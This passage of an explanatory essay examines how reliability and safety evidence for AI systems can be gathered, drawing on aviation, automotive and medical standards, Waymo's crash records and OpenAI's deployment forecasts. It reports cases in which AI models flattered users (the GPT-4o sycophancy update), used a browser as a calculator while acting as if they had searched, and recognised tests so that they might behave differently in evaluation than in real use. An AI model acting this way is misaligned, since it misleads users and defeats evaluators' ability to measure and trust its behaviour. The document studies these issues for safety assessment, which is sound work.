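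Long tasks suitable for testing AI systems are scarce. METR, a research organisation, rates AI systems by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours (only two working days) are unreliable with its current tasks. METR was measuring ability rather than safety, but safety tests need long tasks too.

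The simulated surroundings also have to be convincing. Williams and colleagues used a newer model to replay about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the damage they wanted to predict, so another language model simulated the software tools' responses. A third model then compared the last part of a real session with its simulated version and tried to pick out the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the tool simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that one simulated turn is realistic, but small differences could add up over many turns.

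Importance sampling also becomes harder. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to whole conversations that multiplies the weights from successive turns. If each weight were either 2 or one half, the product after 20 turns could range from about a millionth to about a million, and a few conversations could dominate the estimate.

### From a test score to hours of use

Engineers can use the Arrhenius law to estimate how long a part will last at normal temperatures from a shorter test at high heat. No established law relates the difficulty of an AI test to time in use in this way, so a chatbot's resistance to a very clever attack does not show that it can run for any particular number of weeks without failing.

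*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that would at least quantify the risk. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise for a car's camera. A program called RoMA then makes many slightly disturbed copies of each test image and records, for each copy, the highest confidence the system gives to a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the program uses the curve to calculate the chance of a score high enough to count as a failure. A second program, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither program needs access to the system's internals, so a regulator could repeat the test after every update.

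The proposal usefully makes somebody state an acceptable failure rate in public before the test begins, but its main example is less convincing. Levy and Perl apply aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours to automatic emergency braking. They use Hoeffding's inequality to set the margin for error. For scores between 0 and 1, limiting the margin to t with 99% confidence requires ln(100)/(2t²) images. That is about 23,000 images for a margin of one percentage point, but 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative but offer no other way to reach the target.

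Using the bell curve is also an extrapolation. A one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, where a few thousand samples give no direct evidence about the curve's shape. In a check on text with random typing errors, RoMA's estimate came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That error is small for a system that fails about 5% of the time, but it is 1.7 million times the braking target.

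The units also differ, since the target is a rate per hour and the test measures a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before, so converting the probability into an hourly rate requires a model of how failures cluster in time.

Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept, and it contains no measured failure rate. They exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and they report that scores from language models often fail the bell-curve check. Such a certificate could be useful for a narrow vision system allowed to fail 1% of the time, but it can't yet support a claim of one failure in a billion hours or a claim about years of public use of a chatbot.

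### Nobody knows the future operational profile

A developer can reuse the operational profile of its previous model. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write another. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the predictions before looking at the results from real use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations across this and earlier releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

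The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

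Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without these, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that use changed little between successive chat models, at least in ways that affected the forecasts. Williams and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, a chatbot that gains access to its users' bank accounts will receive requests that nobody sent to the old version.

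Replaying conversations doesn't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Outside evaluators have an additional difficulty because companies usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for an outsider to spot a large problem.

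### When a model recognises a test

An airbag inflator ages in the same way in an oven whether or not anybody is testing it. A language model may respond to signs that it is in a test, and it may then behave better, or worse, than it would in real use. Researchers call the ability to notice this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 by showing the model records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often its written reasoning discussed how it was being overseen:

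| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29.06% |

The model seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Replayed conversations mostly lack these clues, which is a strong argument for testing with replays.

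The ability to tell tests from real use is widespread among AI models and seems to be growing. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records from tests and real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

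Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the two conditions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models which said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness.

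The effect is therefore probably small for many models, but a small effect can ruin an estimate of a rare failure. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in 10,000, and only when it sees no sign of a test. Its failure rates in testing and in use then differ by 0.01 percentage points. A study looking for gaps of 1% would miss this difference, and tests the model could recognise would not reveal the behaviour, however many were run. At 100 million conversations a day, the model would fail 10,000 times a day. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

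### Finding faults without a rate

A developer can reply that it runs these tests mainly to find faults, which doesn't require a failure rate. If a model gives a dangerous answer even in an artificial test, that proves it can give one. The harmful answers that Angell and colleagues drew from Llama were real outputs of the unaltered model, and a developer who had tried each request once would have missed most of them. Engineers can also use the simulated lane changes to find dangerous situations and recreate them on a test track. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have caught the browser habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to have it. However, the fault was fairly common, and they checked only afterwards.

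Even inaccurate forecasts can help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing adversarial requests on a fixed budget. They chose the better one 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

After finding a fault, the developer can retrain the model and send the same request again. If 10,000 new answers are all harmless, the developer can use the rule of three to estimate that the failure rate for that exact wording is below about 3 in 10,000. Rephrasings still need to be tested, because in the Llama example a change of wording raised the estimated risk ten-thousandfold.

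## When a service record counts as proof

A product that wasn't built to a safety standard may still have worked for years without hurting anyone. Several standards let its maker offer that record in place of the missing evidence about its design, which is called a proven-in-use claim. The best known is IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, which grades them by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) quotes the standard's definition, under which a component is proven in use if dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that relies on it to reach its required SIL.

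### What the record has to contain

As Butler and Finelli argued, software has a failure rate because its inputs are random. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) covers programs with many faults by using a theorem about the sum of many streams of rare events. If each fault causes failures rarely and independently of the others, the combined failures arrive at a roughly constant rate, so engineers can use the rule of three.

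The theorem holds only under certain conditions, which are also the requirements for a useful record. The units must be alike and must have worked in surroundings typical of the intended use. The maker must notice and record every failure, and know how long each unit ran. The failure rate must also stay constant, so the units must not be ageing.

A system's operating conditions can easily change, as they did for the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The machine's early record therefore came partly from operators who were too slow to trigger the fault.

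Failures and operating hours are hard to count accurately. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, points out that customers may not report a software glitch that soon disappears, and that a backup can hide a failure by taking over. Some of the units may be spares in storage. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 units and claims a full year of operation for each, or 87.6 million hours. If a third of them are spares and the rest run for eight hours a day, the actual total is about 19.5 million hours. If customers also report only half the failures, a record with no reported failures is equivalent to at most 9.7 million fully monitored hours, a ninth of the original claim.

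A record must also cover enough time. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A million copies would accumulate 35 billion hours and then all fail on the same day. The age of each unit matters in the same way, as the solid-state drives and airbag inflators showed.

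### How many hours the standards ask for

An annex to IEC 61508 gives the failure-free exposure that would support each level. It is guidance and not a binding requirement. These are the figures for 95% confidence, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, for systems in constant or frequent use | Failure-free demands, for systems that rarely have to act |
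|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 300,000 |

The table's hours come from applying the rule of three to the stricter end of each range. For 99% confidence, the required hours rise by about half. (The published copy of the table gives 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, which is less than at 95% and probably a misprint for 4.6 million.) On Schäbe and Braband's rough assumptions, the Therac-25 had treated perhaps 50,000 patients by June 1985, just before its first known overdose. Even if each treatment counted as an hour, that would be a sixtieth of the hours the table requires for SIL 1.

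The table comes from the standard's second edition, published in 2010. Schäbe and Braband wrote in 2015 that the annex was controversial and under revision. IEC committees have since worked on a third edition, so a maker planning such a claim should check which edition applies.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, requires less confidence than IEC 61508. When there have been no failures, its formula gives the required hours as −ln(1 − C)/λ, where C is the confidence level and λ is the highest acceptable failure rate. C is 70%, so a limit of one failure in 10 million hours requires 12 million hours without a failure, compared with 30 million under IEC 61508. A product that only just met the limit would have a 30% chance of running for 12 million hours without a failure, and a 5% chance of doing so for 30 million. The strictest automotive class, ASIL D, has a limit of one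 failure in a billion hours, which requires 1.2 billion hours. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would reach that total in three years, provided the part stayed the same.

A European railway standard, EN 50129, recommends a million hours of operation for its two highest levels, with at least two years' experience on different equipment. A million hours without a failure support an upper bound of three failures per million hours, which is 30 times too high even for the lenient end of SIL 3 in the table above. The hours therefore can't be enough on their own, and the standard also calls for a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. The two-year minimum is useful because a company can't meet it by installing more units.

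DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, doesn't set a required number of hours of service or assign failure rates to software. An applicant can ask for some credit for a product's service history, but must agree with the certification authority on how much history is enough. They consider the length of the history, the errors recorded in it, the quality of problem reporting and version control, and any differences between the old use and the new one. By 2021, RTCA, which publishes the standard, had asked a committee for further guidance on service history because industry wanted to use more ready-made and open-source software in aircraft.

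Daniels and Tudor think the aviation approach is right. They object that the hourly calculations assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, although its memory and surroundings keep changing. They accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between uses. Their main evidence for the aviation approach is that in nearly 30 years no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B, the previous version, failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is itself a service record, but of a way of developing software. It leaves out accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were wrong, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

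### Counting years of follow-up

Britain's scheme for rating hip and knee implants counts years of follow-up instead of total exposure, which can be large even when every implant was fitted recently. The Orthopaedic Data Evaluation Panel, a group of independent experts, gives each implant a number for years of follow-up and a letter for the strength of the evidence. A rating of 10A* means ten years of follow-up and the strongest evidence grade. An implant in use for only three years can't have a ten-year rating, even if surgeons have fitted it in 100,000 patients.

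The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service in England, set the matching benchmark for hips in 2014. No more than 5% of patients should need the implant replaced within ten years. A few hundred patients can be enough to show that an implant meets this benchmark. If surgeons follow 400 people for the full ten years and 12 need a replacement, the 95% upper confidence bound on the replacement rate is just under 5%.

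Requiring a ten-year record would make patients wait a decade for any improvement, so the scheme gives provisional ratings from three years, and the benchmark also accepts a projected replacement rate. But a projection depends on its assumptions about later years, and replacements can rise quickly, as they did with metal-on-metal hips. Counting replacements also misses patients who live with a painful implant because they are too ill for another operation. Still, the rating shows how old the evidence is.

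### Ariane 4's record and Ariane 5's flight

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked well in Ariane 4. Engineers had reused a complete subsystem, the inertial reference platform, which tracks a rocket's position and movement. Schäbe and Braband describe the decision as a proven-in-use argument that led the engineers to test less.

The software had to convert certain measurements into a smaller number format. The Ariane 4 programmers had protected four variables against values too large to convert. To limit the processor's workload, they left three others unprotected, believing that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three, horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's sideways motion. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The main and backup computers ran the same program,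 and both crashed. The autopilot then misread their diagnostic data as position and velocity, and the rocket was lost.

Schäbe and Braband suppose that the software component worked without error in all 116 Ariane 4 missions. That count runs to 2003, so the engineers had fewer flights to judge from when Ariane 5 first flew in 1996. Even 116 flights without error would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 39 flights, which is weak evidence for a safety-critical part. More Ariane 4 flights would not have helped, because no Ariane 4 flight took the unprotected variable out of range. The record was good evidence only about Ariane 4's trajectory, but the engineers could have tested the software on the ground against Ariane 5's.

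To prevent this mistake, IEC 61508 requires an analysis of every difference between the old and new surroundings. Omron, which makes industrial controls, lists a further condition that limits a proven-in-use component to the functions and interfaces its evidence covers. These rules would have prompted the right question about Ariane 5, but they would still have depended on somebody knowing that sideways motion mattered to the software.

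### What a change does to the record

The rules are just as strict about changes to the product. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) states that past operation counts under IEC 61508 only if it was of an identical system under identical conditions. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) states that, for machine learning, the compiled program and the processor chip must be exactly the same, and the record must be long, for example a year or more. A developer that retrains its model every month would never have more than a month of usable history.

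ISO 26262 leaves more room for argument. A worked example in the standard's guidance (ISO, 2012) includes an analysis of changes, so a maker can try to show that a modification does not affect safety. Aviation authorities also consider what each modification could have affected.

Schäbe and Braband say that a component whose bugs have been fixed usually counts as a different component. Many engineers therefore restart the service record after a failure and a repair. Salako and Muhammad, citing work by Littlewood and Wright, say that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing.

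With a simple confidence bound, whether it is more cautious to restart the count after a failure or keep the full record depends on when the failure happened. Suppose the target is one failure in 10 million hours at 95% confidence. Restarting requires 30 million hours without a failure, while keeping the record with its one failure requires about 47 million hours in total. If the failure came after 1 million hours, keeping the record means another 46 million, so restarting is quicker. If it came after 29 million, keeping the record means only 18 million more. An assessor who wants to be safe can require whichever takes longer.

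### Using the old record for the new version

Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider the ban on evidence from before a change too strict. Hours of operation from before a change are not a sample of the new system's behaviour, but they remain relevant because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The researchers judge how relevant they are with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the beliefs an assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. The assessor adds a probability, φ, that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

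The probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one needs its own evidence. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the system, the new version should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one would have failed too. If they repair a known fault, the assessor can look at how often similar repairs have made a system less safe.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated in a city during autumn and winter and will continue in spring and summer. The car stays the same. In the colder months, 14% of the situations it meets are difficult, compared with 9% in the warmer ones, which supports a φ of 90%. The assessor also starts with 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000. The assessor wants to show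 that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 in summer.

After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to about 89.9%. The winter record adds as much confidence as about 120 more summer situations would, roughly an eighth of its length. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) found that old evidence helps most while there is still little experience after the change.

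More good evidence about the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which confidence in the new version rises until the old version has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls. The assessor is fairly sure that the new version is no worse, but has not said when it might be worse. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the new version is worse precisely when the old one is extremely reliable, so evidence that the old one is extremely reliable counts against the new one. The seasonal example rests on the same kind of belief, but its winter record stops at 1,000 situations.

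The problem disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate. Adding an independent monitor can justify this. Knowing that newer development methods usually give better products can't, because it says nothing about these two versions in particular. Under the stronger belief, confidence keeps rising as the old record grows. With an unlimited clean record for the old version and n clean demands on the new one, it approaches

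φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where p is the highest acceptable chance of failure per demand and ε is the stricter goal that the assessor already has some confidence in.

Before the new version has run at all, n is zero and the formula gives φ. If φ is 90%, even an endless record without failures for the old version leaves the assessor no more than 90% confident in the new one. With p at one in 1,000 and ε at one in 10,000, reaching 95% still takes about 830 demands on the new version without a failure. The rule of three would require about 3,000, so the old version's record reduces the testing needed by more than two-thirds.

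A high φ is harder to justify for a retrained AI model than for an added monitor. Retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere, so the new version may fail in situations the old one handled well. A developer could estimate φ from how many of its earlier updates made safety worse, but would first have to measure each version's safety well enough to tell.

### When the record omits the type of failure

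A record can cover the right version, conditions and hours and still mislead if it counts failures without distinguishing their types. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a driverless car may continue with its planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. The paper compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only that the monitor failed.

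In one example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence that it meets a very strict limit. It then fails once, and the confidence drops. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many. Both calculations use conservative Bayesian inference, so the first assessor is as cautious as the record allows and still reaches a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

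The difference arises because a reliable monitor might almost never fail in one of the two ways. If the record shows that the monitor missed a danger, and a good monitor would hardly ever do that, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. If the record shows only "one failure", the assessor can attribute it to the less harmful type. In the example, the assessor believes that each type of failure has at least a one in a million billion chance of occurring. Without that belief, no number of correct decisions would restore the lost confidence.

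If there have been no failures, it makes no difference that the record omits failure types. If there have been some, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest confidence that results. Their reliability targets are illustrative and can't be converted into accidents per mile, so the factor of a thousand applies only to this example.

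If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers can't tell from the outcome alone whether the braking was necessary. To record the type correctly, they have to reconstruct what the car would have done if the monitor hadn't braked. They need stored records of the sensor data, the software version and the driving conditions at the time, and they have to rely on a simulation that may be wrong.

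## What the records of deployed AI systems show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes both its crashes and the number of miles its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Few operators of AI systems publish how much their systems are used, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without that figure. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

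### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The June 2026 update, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) covered, gives these rates. The last two columns convert them into approximate numbers of crashes over the whole distance:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
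|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 3 | 50 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 66 | 371 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 156 | 863 |

The human rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its taxis drive most. For the last row, it also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower, rather than 82% lower.

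Other differences between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark are harder to remove. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo lacks the data on human mileage by time of day that it would need to adjust for this. Its cities also get little snow. The benchmark covers all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

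Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The figures were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of the newest vehicles, which have modern safety aids, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap.

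Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in that study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives that reduction as 96% and the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%. The newer figures use the same methods as the published papers, but reviewers have not checked each update.

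### Which outcomes the mileage can support

Waymo's cars had three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. This is strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer of them. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction probably lies between about 83% and 99%. The count itself is also uncertain, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 94% to 88%.

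The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its total distance is still less than the 275 million death-free miles in the RAND calculation.

Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in each of Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these cities than for others. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about eight such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of recording none. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 5.4 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes, and the chance of recording none would have been 29%.

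The reported reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the comparison group. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, while Waymo's cars have 0.70 and 0.57. Waymo's crash rate is therefore slightly lower in Phoenix, but the reported reduction is smaller there, at 72% compared with 90% in San Francisco.

Waymo breaks down its results by city and type of crash, but not by software version. Its fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so a version in service for six weeks would cover 24 million miles and have about 17 injury crashes at the usual rate. If an update had doubled that rate, there would be about 34, and engineers would almost certainly notice. But if an update had doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number would rise only from 0.33 to 0.65, and the most likely result would still be none.

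### Dangerous driving that the crash rates miss

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the cars' software misjudged how the pickup would move. Waymo corrected the software across its fleet and filed a recall with NHTSA. Nobody was hurt, so neither crash counts as an injury crash, but the second one shows that a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake before anyone corrects it.

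Two years later, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their warning signals on. When a car does this without hitting anyone, the mile still counts as crash-free in the statistics. In both recalls, ordinary service revealed a design fault that had remained after Waymo's earlier testing.

### Early recalls of medical AI

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market as DePuy's hip implant did, on the grounds that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 AI devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement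 errors.

Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the same route. Part of the difference may arise because AI devices are newer, since a device that is one year old can't have had a late recall. But a calculation that allows for the devices' different ages also shows that recalls were more frequent early on. After one year 96.6% of devices had not been recalled, after three years 93.5%, and after five 91.8%. That share fell by 3.4 percentage points in the first year, about 1.6 a year in the next two, and less than one a year in the two after that.

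This pattern suggests that the faults were present at clearance and were discovered through use. It is weak evidence that the devices get safer with age, because few of them are old. Makers could also have corrected late faults through software updates that they didn't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those updates.

In an earlier study, AI-enabled medical devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found a weaker link after adjusting for other differences between them. Of these devices, 43 had a recall, typically about 15 months after authorization. Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, devices with missing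 information about such a study had an estimated 1.39 times the recall hazard, but the 95% range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect.

The AI was not necessarily at fault in these recalls. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problems among recalled devices concerned use, such as operating the product in a way its maker had not expected. Testing the algorithm on stored scans would not reveal such problems.

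### When the patients change

To find out whether a device becomes less accurate over time, researchers have to apply the same model to new patients year after year, because recall statistics don't measure this. In a 2017 study, Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build models that predicted kidney injury during a hospital stay, then checked the models over the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overstated the risk itself.

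Performance drift is a change in how well a fixed model works as its surroundings change. If a model increasingly overestimates patients' risk but still ranks them correctly, a hospital that uses it only to decide which patients to see first may notice nothing, while a hospital that treats everybody above a certain predicted risk will treat more and more people unnecessarily. Drift can also be sudden. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alarm because changes in its patients during the Covid-19 pandemic had caused spurious alerts.

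### Doctors' unaided work after using AI

An AI system can keep working as well as it did at first while the people who work with it get worse at their jobs. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without this help once they had become used to it.

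The researchers reviewed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres carried out without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this 6-point fall. If the 6-point figure is right and the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients out of every 1,000 after the software arrived.

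This could be a slow failure that certification would miss. The software may raise detection rates whenever it is on, so a record of AI-assisted examinations would look good. The damage would appear only when the software was unavailable, perhaps years after approval, and the hospital would probably blame the doctor.

But the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and no group of doctors worked through the same six months without the software. The mix of patients may have changed, especially if doctors began to choose which examinations to do with AI. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of reactions from Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

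A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI software during colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after it was taken away. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software, and 36.3% after. Their increase from 31.9% to 36.3% was not statistically significant once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

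The Norwegian trial planned the comparison in advance and removed the software completely, which makes it stronger than the Polish study in some respects. But it had no parallel group without AI, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the 95% range included a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial could have missed a real but moderate loss of skill. Most doctors had done only about 100 to 300 examinations with the software before losing it. Neither study shows what happens after ten years, or to a doctor who trains with AI from the start.

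### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

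The update had passed several kinds of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes sets of prepared questions, safety checks, hands-on trials by experts, and a comparison in which a small number of users tried the new version. The prepared tests generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users in the comparison seemed to like the update.

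More users in that trial might have made the result worse, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened another part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. Littlewood and Strigini worried about test oracles that miss failures, and the oracle here probably counted some failures as successes.

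Full release exposed the fault within days, so a short service record can be very effective at revealing failures that are common and that people recognise. It would have been less effective at revealing a milder form of flattery that slowly made users more dependent on the chatbot.

### Safeguards in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The model may give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

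Failures that become more likely as a conversation gets longer resemble wear-out, except that the model version does not change and each new conversation starts afresh. Millions of short conversations therefore give little evidence about a very long one, just as a large fleet of new fuel pumps gives little evidence about old ones. An operator has to record failures by conversation length to find the problem. OpenAI did not publish a failure rate for any length.

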